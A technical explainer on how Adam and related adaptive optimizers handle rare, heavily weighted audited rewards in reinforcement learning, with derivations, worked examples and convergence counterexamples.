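# Adam and other adaptive optimizers when rewards are rare and large

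## Rare audited rewards and the Adam update

Adam is an algorithm for training neural networks. Training changes a model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its outputs) in many small steps. At each step, a program computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls with each parameter, and an optimizer such as Adam uses the gradient to change the parameters. Kingma and Ba proposed the method for noisy objectives in *Adam* (2014), and it or its close variant AdamW is now the usual choice for large language models. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, which a few earlier methods also did but plain gradient descent does not.

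Adam's division does little harm when gradients stay roughly the same size from step to step. Its effect is harder to judge when a few gradients are a hundred times larger than the rest and carry information that the others lack. Reinforcement learning produces such gradients when human experts check only a small random share of a model's outputs, and each checked reward has to represent many unchecked ones.

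### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning a language model produces an output y for a prompt x, and the output earns a reward R. The model acts as a policy, written π, which assigns a probability to every possible output. Training should raise the average reward J, and the slope of J with respect to the parameters θ has a convenient form, which Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, write as

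```
∇J(θ) = E[ (R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]
```

E is the average over prompts and outputs. The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the output y more probable, so the formula pushes the model toward outputs with high reward and away from outputs with low reward. The number b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and so the average of ∇ log π is zero. A good baseline reduces the noise, but much of it remains. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) give the example of learning to fold a jacket, where one attempt in four succeeds and an attempt that flattens the jacket earns no more than one that never touches it.

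A training program can't compute the average in the formula exactly, so it estimates it by sampling some outputs and evaluating the expression for each. The estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true gradient. Optimizers conventionally minimize, so the loss here is minus the reward, and the expected objective F is the loss averaged over the randomness in sampling and checking. A stationary point is a parameter setting at which the gradient of F is zero. Minima are stationary points, but for objectives as complicated as those of neural networks, theorems usually guarantee no more than reaching a stationary point.

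### Auditing a random share

Expert judgments are slow and expensive, so Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested asking for them at random. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, he describes an autonomous system that has a small chance, say 0.001%, of consulting a human at each decision. Whether or not it consults the human, it acts on a prediction of what the human would say. One person can then oversee many systems, and can spend hours on a judgment that a system made in seconds.

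A companion essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes the idea in terms of ordinary supervised learning. While the system runs, people label a random subset of its decisions and train it on those labels. They choose the subset only after the system has decided. As long as the learner cannot predict which decisions will be chosen, the labeled decisions cannot differ noticeably from the unlabeled ones, so a learner that behaves well on the labeled decisions must also behave well on the rest.

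Christiano's learner fills in the missing judgments by prediction. A more direct scheme feeds the experts' rewards straight into the policy gradient and lets every other output contribute an expert reward of zero. Call an output that an expert has scored an audited sample, and the probability p of scoring any given output the audit rate. Left alone, the scheme would shrink the expert reward by a factor of p on average. The remedy is to multiply each audited reward by the audit weight 1/p, a device that survey statisticians call inverse probability weighting. For an output whose full reward is r, the weighted reward is r/p with probability p and zero otherwise, and two lines give its mean and variance:

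```
mean      =  p·(r/p) + (1 − p)·0   =  r
variance  =  p·(r/p)² − r²         =  r²(1/p − 1)
```

The weighted reward has the correct mean at every audit rate, but its variance increases as audits become rarer. With r = 1 and p = 0.01, the weighted reward is 100 for one output in a hundred, on average, and zero for the rest. Its variance is 99 and its standard deviation is about 9.95, or about ten times the unweighted reward.

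| Audit rate | Audit weight | Variance (r = 1) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 31.6 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 99,999 | 316 |

Averaging over more outputs reduces the noise slowly. At a 1% audit rate, an expert checks about ten of 1,000 outputs, and the average weighted reward over all 1,000 still has a standard deviation of 0.31 around its true value of 1. About 37% of runs of 100 outputs contain no audit.

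An automatic score can reduce the variance of the reward. Suppose every output gets a score c, and an audit only corrects it. The reward is then c for an unaudited output and c + (r − c)/p for an audited one. The mean is again r, and the variance falls to (r − c)²(1/p − 1). At p = 0.01 and r = 1, a score that differs from the expert's judgment by 0.2 reduces the variance from 99 to about 4. The automatic score supplies a routine gradient at every step, and an occasional audited sample adds a spike, a single gradient much larger than its recent predecessors. If the score has a systematic flaw that only experts notice, the correction comes entirely from the spikes.

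### From SGD to Adam

Here g is the gradient estimate at the current step, α is the step size and t is the step number. The four methods below apply their rules to each parameter separately.

```
SGD        θ ← θ − α·g

AdaGrad    s ← s + g²
           θ ← θ − α·g / √s

RMSProp    v ← beta2·v + (1 − beta2)·g²
           θ ← θ − α·g / (√v + ε)

Adam       m ← beta1·m + (1 − beta1)·g
           v ← beta2·v + (1 − beta2)·g²
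           m′ = m / (1 − beta1^t)
           v′ = v / (1 − beta2^t)
           θ ← θ − α·m′ / (√v′ + ε)
```

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient. AdaGrad also divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of that parameter's past squared gradients. Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, designed it for data in which some highly predictive features seldom appear. A parameter tied to such a feature has a gradient of zero most of the time, so its sum stays small and it takes a large step when the feature appears. A parameter that receives a routine gradient at every step and an occasional spike is a different case, and much of what follows depends on which case a training run resembles.

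AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients never shrinks, so its steps get smaller over time. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) note in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that this rapid decay hurts performance in deep learning, where gradients are dense. RMSProp replaces the sum with a decaying average. In a lecture transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Geoffrey Hinton derives RMSProp from rprop, an older method that divides each gradient by its own magnitude and so keeps only the sign. Rprop fails on mini-batches (the small random sets of samples behind each step) because every batch gets a different divisor. Hinton's solution was to make the divisor "pretty much the same for nearby mini-batches", a condition that gradient spikes disrupt.

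Adam also keeps a decaying average of the gradient itself. This average, m, is the first moment, and v is the second moment. Their decay rates are beta1 and beta2, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. AdamW follows the same rule but also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, separately from the gradient.

The two lines with primes are the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. With beta2 = 0.999, the first gradient gives v = 0.001·g², and dividing by 1 − 0.999 restores g². Without that correction, RMSProp's first step would be about 32 times too large. After 5,000 steps, the correction changes v by less than 1%.

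Beta2 determines how far back v reaches. A gradient from k steps ago enters v with weight (1 − beta2)·beta2^k. The memory window is 1/(1 − beta2) steps, the time this weight takes to fall to a little over a third of its starting value. Kingma and Ba recommend beta1 = 0.9, beta2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, which gives a window of 1,000 steps. Developers who pretrain large language models often use beta1 = 0.9 and beta2 = 0.95, which shortens the window to 20 steps.

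At p = 0.01 and one sample per step, a window of 1,000 steps (beta2 = 0.999) contains ten audits on average, while a window of 20 steps (beta2 = 0.95) contains 0.2. The average number of audits per window is p/(1 − beta2). When it is well above one, v has a fair chance of settling near the true mean square of the gradient. If it is well below one, most windows contain no audit, and v mostly reflects the routine gradient until an audit causes a spike. The number of audits grows in proportion to batch size, so a run with 100 outputs per step averages one audit per step.

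Kingma and Ba point out that multiplying all gradients by a constant doesn't change Adam's steps (if ε is negligible), because m and √v grow by the same factor. If audited samples supplied the only gradient, an audit weight of 100 would therefore train the model in the same way as a weight of 1. The audit weight can affect Adam's steps only by changing the size of the spikes relative to the routine gradient.

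### Why an unbiased gradient can give a biased step

SGD's step is −α·g with α constant, so its average step is −α times the average of g. If the audit weighting makes g unbiased, the average step follows the negative gradient of the expected objective and is zero at a stationary point. The variance of g makes the path erratic, which smaller steps or larger batches can reduce, but it does not change where the path tends to go.

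RMSProp and Adam divide by √v, and v includes the square of the gradient g in the numerator, so a large g also increases its own divisor. The mean of a ratio does not generally equal the ratio of the means, and here the difference gives large gradients less weight than they should have.

A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Say a parameter has a routine gradient of −0.5 at every step, and an audited sample adds +100 with probability 0.01. The average gradient is +0.5, so the parameter should decrease. The mean square of the gradient is 99.25. If v equals this value before each step and there is no momentum (beta1 = 0), the average of g/√v should be positive.

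| Divisor | Average of g/√v |
|---|---|
| Constant, √99.25 | +0.050 |
| √v with beta2 = 0.999 | +0.046 |
| √v with beta2 = 0.95 | −0.010 |
| √v with beta2 = 0 (sign of g only) | −0.98 |

With β₂ = 0.999, the division shortens the average step by about a tenth. With β₂ = 0.95, it reverses the step's direction, because the audited gradient raises its own divisor from about 10 to 24. Its contribution drops from 10 to 4.1, which is less than the 5.1 that the 99 routine steps add up to in the opposite direction. The calculation is artificial because it holds v fixed before each step. In a real run, v stays high for a while after each spike, so the later routine steps shrink too, which works against the reversal.

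In *AdaShift*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2018) identify this correlation between g and v as the basic cause of Adam's known failures to converge. They also prove that, without momentum, if v has a fixed distribution and is independent of the current gradient, gradients of every size get the same expected step size, and convergence reduces to the case of plain SGD. Dividing by an independent v can lengthen or shorten the average step along each parameter, but it cannot create a drift when the average gradient is zero.

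Taniguchi, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar diagnosis for general smooth objectives in *ADOPT*. Their bound for RMSProp guarantees only that it reaches some region around a stationary point, because the dependence between g and v leaves a term that more training does not remove. For small steps, that term is roughly 4·D·G²·√(1 − beta2), where D is the number of parameters and G² is a ceiling on the gradient's mean square. With D in the billions, the bound is far too loose to predict anabout a real network, but the form of the term is still informative. A longer memory window shrinks it, and rare auditing enlarges it because a gradient made up only of audited rewards has a mean square proportional to 1/p.

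The obvious fix is to divide by the previous step's v, which does not yet contain the current gradient. Taniguchi and colleagues show that this works for RMSProp but not in general for Adam, because Adam's first moment still contains older gradients that went into v. Their method, ADOPT, divides each gradient by the previous v before averaging. Practitioners have been slow to adopt such fixes. AdamW remains more common in large language model training than AMSGrad, an earlier fix that never lets the divisor shrink, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory.

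The bias certainly exists, but how much it matters in practice is an open question. Reddi and colleagues built a simple problem in which Adam ends at the worst available point, yet people train very good models with Adam every day. Part of the answer must lie in how Adam handles a single spike, both when it arrives and in the steps after it. It also matters whether the bias changes where training comes to rest or only delays getting there, what conditions guarantee that unmodified Adam still finds a stationary point, and when the division that causes the bias makes a rare signal stronger instead. Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain SGD often matches AdamW in reinforcement learning for language models, which raises the practical question of whether the choice of optimizer determines if experts' corrections reach the model at all when one output in a hundred is audited.

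## One audited sample followed through Adam step by step

Suppose one parameter's routine gradient has been −1 for thousands of steps. Adam's first moment m has settled at −1 and its second moment v at 1, so every step raises the parameter by the learning rate. Then an expert audits an output. The expert's reward gives a gradient of +2, and dividing by the 1% audit rate makes it +200. The gradient returns to −1 at the next step and stays there.

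The audit calls for a lower parameter. SGD would lower it by 200 times the length of a routine step and then carry on as before. Adam's response is harder to work out, because the spike enters both m and v and fades from them at different rates. The calculation below uses beta1 = 0.9, ignores ε at first, and measures distances in Adam's learning rate, which here is also the length of a routine step. At k steps after the audit, the two averages are

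```
m = −1 + (1 − beta1)·201·beta1^k
v =  1 + A·beta2^k          with A ≈ (1 − beta2)·200²
```

A is the amount the spike adds to v. It is 40 with beta2 = 0.999 and 2,000 with beta2 = 0.95, because a shorter memory window gives each new gradient more weight. On the audit step, m jumps to 19.1 in both cases, while √v jumps to 6.4 with beta2 = 0.999 and 44.7 with beta2 = 0.95. The parameter falls by 19.1/6.4 = 2.98 learning rates with beta2 = 0.999. With beta2 = 0.95 it falls by only 0.43, so a gradient 200 times the usual size produces a step less than half the usual length.

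### The total push

The spike affects more than the first step because it stays in m, losing a tenth of its remaining size at each step. Its total effect is the sum of its contributions to the first step and all later ones. AdaShift (Zhou et al.) divides this sum by the gradient and calls the result the net update factor. For SGD with momentum, the factor is the learning rate, so momentum spreads a gradient's effect over time without changing the total. For Adam, the factor also depends on v, which the spike has just changed.

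Write G for the size of the spike and α for the learning rate. If the spike accounts for nearly all of v, G cancels:

```
push = α · Σ (1 − beta1)·beta1^k·G / √v

       where √v ≈ G·√(1 − beta2)·beta2^(k/2)

     = α · (1 − beta1)/√(1 − beta2) · Σ (beta1/√beta2)^k

     = α · (1 − beta1) / [ √(1 − beta2) · (1 − beta1/√beta2) ]
```

The push is capped at 31.8 learning rates with beta2 = 0.999 and 5.8 with beta2 = 0.95, even for a spike of 2,000 or 2 million. The spike of 200 comes close to the cap, with an exact push of 31.4 learning rates in the first case and 5.8 in the second.

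The audit weight of 100 was supposed to make one audited output count for a hundred. Without it, the gradient of +2 would have pushed the parameter by about 2 learning rates. The weight increases that push only about 16-fold with the long window and threefold with the short one.

The cap depends on the spike fading from m faster than from √v, which requires beta2 to be larger than beta1², or 0.81 here. Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, analyze nearly the same single spike and prove that under this condition no step can exceed a limit that doesn't depend on the spike's size. For the two settings used here, this limit is 7.3 and 1.2 learning rates. If beta2 is smaller than beta1², v can return to normal while m still holds a large remnant of the spike. With beta2 = 0.5, a spike of 200 would push the parameter by about 56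 learning rates and a spike of 20,000 by about 1,400. Common settings keep beta2 well above beta1². Patitucci and Mokhtari's own optimizer divides each gradient before averaging it, which keeps the response to a single spike bounded at any decay rates.

ADOPT removes the cap altogether by dividing by the previous step's v. That v is 1 in this example, so plain ADOPT would let the full 200 through, as SGD does. The spike would still enter v afterwards and shrink the later steps.

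### The slow steps afterwards

The table follows the parameter from the audit onward. Negative steps go in the audit's direction and positive steps in the routine direction.

| Steps since the audit | m | Step, beta2 = 0.999 | Step, beta2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | −1.0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0 | 19.1 | −2.98 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 6.0 | −0.94 | −0.17 |
| 20 | 1.4 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| 50 | −0.9 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
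| 100 | −1.0 | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| 200 | −1.0 | +0.17 | +0.97 |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| 3,000 | −1.0 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| 5,000 | −1.0 | +0.89 | +1.00 |

After 29 steps m is negative again, and after 100 the audit has almost no effect on it. By then v has barely begun to fall back in the 0.999 column, and routine steps are still only a sixth of their normal length. They reach half their normal length about 2,600 steps after the audit, compared with about 130 steps when beta2 = 0.95.

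*SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the same mismatch using noisy gradients with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, and inserted a single gradient of 10. The first moment recovered in about 50 steps, while the second was still elevated when the simulation ended, about 170 steps after the spike.

To find the total delay, compare each routine step with the full step that the parameter would have taken if v had stayed at 1. The step's length is 1/√v, so the shortfall is 1 − 1/√v. Adding up the shortfalls gives the number of routine steps lost:

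```
lost steps = Σ [ 1 − 1/√(1 + A·beta2^k) ]

Replace the sum with an integral and substitute s = √(1 + A·beta2^k):

           ≈ 1/(1 − beta2) · ∫ 2/(1 + s) ds,   s from 1 to √(1 + A)

           = 2·ln[ (1 + √(1 + A))/2 ] / (1 − beta2)
```

The formula gives 2,618 lost steps with beta2 = 0.999 and 125 with beta2 = 0.95. Adding the steps one by one gives 2,617 and 123. The number of lost steps grows with the logarithm of the spike's size, so it keeps growing after the push has reached its cap. The next table repeats the calculation for other audit weights, each starting from an expert gradient of +2.

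| Audit weight | Spike (SGD's push) | Push, 0.999 | Steps lost, 0.999 | Push, 0.95 | Steps lost, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 16.9 | 175 | 5.5 | 40 |
| 100 | 200 | 31.4 | 2,617 | 5.8 | 123 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 31.8 | 6,936 | 5.8 | 212 |

With beta2 = 0.999, raising the audit weight from 100 to 1,000 increases the push by 0.4 times the learning rate and the number of lost steps by more than 4,000. A very large audit weight therefore affects Adam almost entirely through the damping.

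Whether the damping helps depends on where the routine gradient points. Here it points against the audit, so slowing it down works in the expert's favor. Once v has recovered, the parameter is about 2,650 learning rates lower than it would have been without the audit, and the push accounts for only 31 of them. If the routine gradient were +1 instead, the expert and the automatic score would agree. The push would still move the parameter about 31 learning rates forward, but the damping would hold it back by about 2,600. An audit that confirms the routine direction therefore leaves the parameter far behind where it would have been without one. Under SGD, the same audit would have put it about 200 steps ahead.

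Much of this apparently severe distortion is only a change of speed. While v stays high, it shrinks the audit's push and the routine steps by the same factor, so Adam behaves like SGD with a smaller learning rate. In the original example, the parameter drops after the audit and then climbs back to its starting value. The climb takes about 200 steps under SGD and about 190 under Adam with beta2 = 0.999. With beta2 = 0.95, v falls quickly during the climb, and the audit's effect is gone after about 80 steps. At a 1% audit rate, the next audit is 100 steps away on average, so the shorter window could change the outcome once audits recur.

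In *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, Kim (2026) proves that damping can shrink useful steps even when the noise has a finite variance. In Kim's construction, a large gradient arrives with probability 1 − beta2, about once per memory window, and points away from the optimum. Small gradients in the opposite direction balance it, so the noise averages zero. With a window of 1,000 steps and a noise variance of 1, the size of the rare gradient is about 32 and that of the balancing ones about 0.03. The average useful step then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the window length. Kim also shows that, for learning rates below a stated ceiling, Adam makes less progress on a smooth convex problem than a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient.

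The comparison with the sign rule doesn't carry over to auditing, because an audited gradient contains the expert's correction, while Kim's rare gradients are pure noise. A rule that nearly ignores noise does well, but a rule based only on signs would give the expert's correction no more weight than any one of a hundred other gradients. The damping still applies to auditing because it depends on the size of past gradients and not on whether they were informative.

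Equal decay rates for m and v would not remove it either. *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues, 2026) shows that Adam's step lags behind changes in gradient size when the two decay rates differ, and that this particular lag vanishes when they are equal. The result covers gradients that change smoothly and keep their sign, but an audit changes the gradient abruptly and flips its sign. With both rates at 0.95, the cap on the push rises from 5.8 to 8.8 learning rates, and the number of lost steps stays at 123 because it depends only on beta2. Equal rates do limit the size of individual steps. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that v then never falls below m², so no step can exceed the learning rate.

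Shrinking the spike before it reaches Adam is more effective. Huang and colleagues found gradients up to 1,000 times the typical size while pretraining language models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The smallest model predicted text better when they set these spikes to zero during training. Zeroing an audited gradient would discard the expert's judgment, but their optimizer, SPAM, keeps a spike's sign and limits its size relative to √v. It also resets both moments periodically. A limit of 50 times √v would cut the spike of 200 to 50. With beta2 = 0.999, the push would fall only from 31.4 to 26.8 learning rates, while the lost steps would fall from 2,617 to 722. With beta2 = 0.95, the push would hardly change and the lost steps would fall from 123 to 71. Under SGD, the same limit would remove three quarters of the expert's correction.

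The more common safeguard is global norm clipping, which scales down the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a typical setup for one of its two games, with Adam at beta2 = 0.999 and gradients clipped to a maximum length of 0.5. If routine gradients already reach the limit, clipping can cancel the audit weight. In the one-parameter example, −1 would become −0.5 and +200 would become +0.5, leaving the audited gradient no larger than a routine one.

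### When audits supply the only gradient

Without the routine gradient, the gradient is zero at every step that has no audit, and the audit weight cancels out of Adam's steps by Kingma and Ba's scaling argument. If earlier audits have faded from v and beta2 = 0.999, one audit moves the parameter by a total of 31.8 learning rates. Most of this movement happens after the audit step. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which models gradients that arrive only with probability p, notes that Adam keeps updating a parameter between them without new information.

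The cancellation holds only if the scale factor stays constant over all steps and ε is zero. *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on training with low-precision numbers, states this condition formally and allows each parameter's gradient to have its own positive factor. Multiplying every reward by 1/p, including any automatic scores, meets the condition, but multiplying only the audited rewards while a routine gradient is present does not, which is why the weight mattered in the earlier example.

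Scaling up the whole reward to strengthen a weak audit signal should therefore leave Adam's steps almost unchanged.

The exception is ε. Adam divides by √v + ε, and scaling the rewards changes √v but not ε. The size of a step relative to the ideal case is therefore √v/(√v + ε). With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, an audit weight of 100 has these effects:

| √v without the weight | Relative step, weight 1 | Relative step, weight 100 | Increase |
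|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.999 | 1.000 | None to speak of |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2-fold |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 50-fold |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100-fold |

For a parameter with large gradients, ε is negligible and the weight cancels. For a parameter with very small gradients, ε is practically the whole divisor, so Adam acts like SGD with momentum and a learning rate of α/ε, and the weight has its full effect. A model usually contains both kinds of parameter, so scaling all rewards by 100 would lengthen the steps of some parameters and leave others unchanged, which changes the direction of the overall update.

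Gradients this small do occur. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a language model with 456 billion parameters, reports gradients between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻⁵ during reinforcement learning, most of them below 10⁻¹⁴. The team found that their training software's default settings, beta2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, could keep training from converging, and switched to beta2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻¹⁵. Because they changed both settings together, it isn't clear how much of the problem came from ε. When √v is 10⁻¹⁴, though, the new ε raises the relative step from one millionth to 0.91. An audit weight of 100 would then lengthen the step by only a tenth.

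The same problem has occurred outside reinforcement learning. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study of networks that break down a language model's internal activity into simpler features, averaging over large batches made the gradients so small that the scale of the loss began to matter. An ε of 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ prevented this. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) replaces Adam's division with an arctangent, which removes ε and makes the steps fully independent of the gradient's scale.

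A large ε brings back some of SGD's sensitivity to gradient size. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) compares several optimizers on a two-parameter toy problem whose objective shrinks the gradient and so slows SGD down. Adam with a large ε slowed down too, while Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ largely avoided the slowdown. A version that kept the averaging in m but dropped the division was also slow, so it must be the division that removes the effect of gradient size. For audits, a large ε would raise the cap on the push and reduce the damping. It would also give up much of the per-parameter scaling that people use Adam for, and Reddi and colleagues prove that for any fixed ε there is still a problem on which Adam fails to converge.

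These calculations hold the gradients fixed, but in a real network the gradients change when the steps change. Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, measured how much this matters for one rare token, which occurred four times in the training text of a small language model. During a run with ε = 10⁻⁸, Kyo recorded how far the token's output parameters would have moved if the same gradients had gone through Adam with a larger ε. Kyo then did separate training runs with the larger ε. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the parameters moved 8.9 to 11.4 times as far as the fixed gradients predicted, and 5.0 to 7.7 times as far with a different output layer. With ε = 10⁻⁵, they moved a little over three times as far, within the fourfold tolerance Kyo had set in advance.

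This is a single token in one family of models, and the test varied ε, not the size of a spike. A plausible explanation is that parameters held back by small steps keep receiving gradients that would have shrunk if they had moved further. The same could happen after an audit. If the routine gradient leads toward a nearby minimum, a parameter that loses 2,617 steps still has that gradient when v recovers, so its progress is only delayed. The one-parameter example can't show this, because its routine gradient stays at −1 whatever the parameter's value.

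## A three-slope problem in which Adam moves the wrong way

Confining a parameter to an interval gives it somewhere to stop even if its gradient never changes, so we can see where Adam ends up. If the average slope of the loss is positive, the left end of the interval is the best value and the right end is the worst. Kingma and Ba had published a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, which have no false minima, but in 2018 Reddi and colleagues used such an interval to show that Adam can end at the worst value.

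The work started from the observation that, in practice, Adam and RMSProp failed to converge on some tasks, such as choosing among a very large number of possible outputs. On these tasks, a few rare mini-batches gave large, informative gradients, and exponential averaging made their influence fade quickly. Audited samples with a large audit weight fit the same description.

### The error in the original proof

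Kingma and Ba's proof concerns online optimization. At each step the optimizer picks a value x before that step's loss function is revealed, then incurs the loss at x. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single value in hindsight. The optimizer succeeds if the average regret per step goes to zero. Ordinary training is a special case in which each mini-batch supplies a loss function.

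The proof follows the distance between x and the best value x\*. Apart from constants, each step adds this term to the bound on the regret:

```
(x_t − x*)² · ( √v_t / α_t  −  √v_{t−1} / α_{t−1} )
```

The second factor is the change in √v/α, the inverse of the effective learning rate. If this change is never negative, the proof can replace the squared distance with its largest possible value, D². The terms then cancel in pairs and leave only D²·√v/α at the last step. When α shrinks as 1/√t, this remainder grows like √T over T steps, so the average regret goes to zero.

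For SGD and AdaGrad, the second factor is never negative, because their effective learning rates never rise. Adam's effective learning rate rises whenever v falls after a large gradient. The term is then negative, so replacing the distance with its maximum lowers the sum, and the result is no longer an upper bound. Kingma and Ba had assumed that this case doesn't occur.

### Slopes of 3, −1 and −1

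Reddi and colleagues also built a counterexample, since a gap in a proof doesn't make the theorem false. The parameter x lies between −1 and 1, and any step that would leave the interval stops at its edge. The loss is Cx at the first step, with C larger than 2, and −x at the next two, and then the three repeat. When C = 3, the three losses add up to x, so the best value of x is −1.

The proof uses no momentum (beta1 = 0) and sets beta2 to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. After a few cycles v settles into a repeating pattern:

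| Slope | v | √v | Step, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

In each cycle, the one correct step lowers x by 1.05 learning rates and the two wrong steps raise it by a total of 1.73, so x rises by 0.68 learning rates per cycle until it reaches +1. After that, each slope of 3 moves x slightly to the left, and the next two steps return it to +1. SGD would lower x by one learning rate per cycle. Adam's average regret settles at 2/3 per step.

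Because its memory is so short, Adam divides each gradient by something close to that gradient's own size. Each update then depends almost entirely on the gradient's sign, and two of the three signs are negative.

In practice, beta2 is set much higher than 0.1, and raising it fixes this problem. With C = 3 and no momentum, Adam drifts in the right direction once beta2 exceeds about 0.47. The counterexample therefore leaves open whether some fixed setting, such as 0.999, avoids this failure on every problem.

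### Rarer and larger slopes

Reddi and colleagues use the three-slope problem to prove their first theorem, that Adam's average regret can stay above zero. Their second theorem is that for every fixed pair of decay rates with beta1 smaller than √beta2, there is a problem on which Adam fails. All the usual settings meet this condition, which also caps the push from a single spike. In the problem for each pair, the slope is C once every C steps and −1 at the others, so the slopes in each cycle add up to +1. C is large enough that the large slope's contribution to v fades long before the next large slope.

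The proof requires a very large C. With beta1 = 0.9, C must be about 480 when beta2 = 0.95 and about 42,600 when beta2 = 0.999. Adam also fails at much smaller values. In an experiment with beta1 = 0.9 and beta2 = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 at one step in 101 and −10 at the others, and Adam went to +1.

The third theorem replaces the fixed order with random draws, as in ordinary training. The slope is C with probability (1 + δ)/(C + 1) and −1 otherwise, so the average slope is δ, a small positive number. A large slope moves x by at most 1/√(1 − beta2) learning rates, however large it is, and occurs about once in C steps, so its average effect falls roughly as 1/C. The small slopes occur at nearly every step, and since v averages about C, their effect falls only as 1/√C. For a large enough C, the small slopes therefore have the greater effect, and the average step points away from the best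 value. In a random version of the experiment, with a slope of 1,010 in 1% of steps, Adam again went to +1.

### Slopes that defeat every fixed setting

The second theorem doesn't cover beta1 at or above √beta2, and its slopes grow without limit as beta2 approaches one. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, closed both gaps by returning to three slopes, 2 + δ, −1 and −1, with the large one barely outweighing the other two. For every fixed beta1 and beta2 below one, and every ε, some δ above zero sends Adam to the wrong end, and no slope is larger than 3.

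Their argument is short because the slopes don't depend on x. Writing b for beta1 and q for beta2, three steps turn m into b³·m plus a constant, and v into q³·v plus a constant. Since b³ and q³ are below one, repeating these maps brings m and v to a fixed cycle of three values each, whatever their starting values. With δ = 0, the cycle is

```
M1 =  (1 − b)(2 + b)  / (1 + b + b²)      V1 = (4 + q + q²)  / (1 + q + q²)
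M2 = −(1 − b)²        / (1 + b + b²)      V2 = (1 + 4q + q²) / (1 + q + q²)
M3 = −(1 − b)(1 + 2b) / (1 + b + b²)      V3 = (1 + q + 4q²) / (1 + q + q²)
```

The slopes 2, −1 and −1 add up to zero, and so do the three values of m. Only M1 is positive, and V1 is the largest of the three values of v. Adam therefore divides the one positive term by more than it divides the negative ones, and the sum

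```
S = M1/√V1 + M2/√V2 + M3/√V3
```

is negative. Adam subtracts S, so x rises although the slopes are balanced. S changes continuously with the slopes, so it must stay negative if the first slope is slightly above 2. But then the summed slope is positive and x ought to fall. The learning rates in the theorem shrink toward zero but have an infinite sum, which is enough to carry x all the way to +1. The average regret tends to 2δ/3.

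In a random version, the slope is 2 + δ with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, independently at each step. With learning rates proportional to 1/√t, x still goes to +1 with probability one, again because of a correlation. Every recent large slope raises both m and v, so m tends to be high when 1/√v is low, and the average of m/√v is therefore lower than the average of m times the average of 1/√v.

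### How much this says about beta2 near one

The theorem chooses δ after beta1 and beta2, so its practical weight depends on how small δ has to be. The largest δ that still sends Adam the wrong way is the value at which the average step is zero. For the fixed order this follows from S = 0, and for the random order from an approximation that works well when beta2 is near one:

| beta1 | beta2 | Largest δ, fixed order | Largest δ, random order |
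|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.0027 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.000053 | 0.0015 |

Near beta2 = 1, δ shrinks in proportion to 1 − beta2. Momentum shrinks it further in the fixed order because m averages over several whole cycles. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed repeating sequence and any beta2, Adam moves the right way if beta1 is close enough to one, because m is then close to the true average of the cycle. Momentum gives little protection in random order because large slopes then come in clusters, and each cluster raises m and v together.

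With Adam's default settings and the slopes in random order, Adam moves the wrong way only if the average slope (δ/3) is below about 0.0005. The typical slope has a size of 1.4, so the average must be nearly 3,000 times smaller than the individual slopes. On a smooth loss, the average gradient becomes that small only near a stationary point, so the same bias would mainly affect where Adam settles.

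The bias is much larger when the large slopes are rare. If a slope of C arrives with probability p and accounts for most of v, then v averages about p·C². Each arrival adds (1 − beta2)·C², which raises v by a fraction (1 − beta2)/p, or 1/N, where N is the number of large slopes per memory window. Step size is proportional to 1/√v, so this increase shrinks the step for a large slope by about half that fraction, 1/(2N). Adam moves the wrong way if this reduction exceeds the margin by which the large slopes outweigh the small ones.

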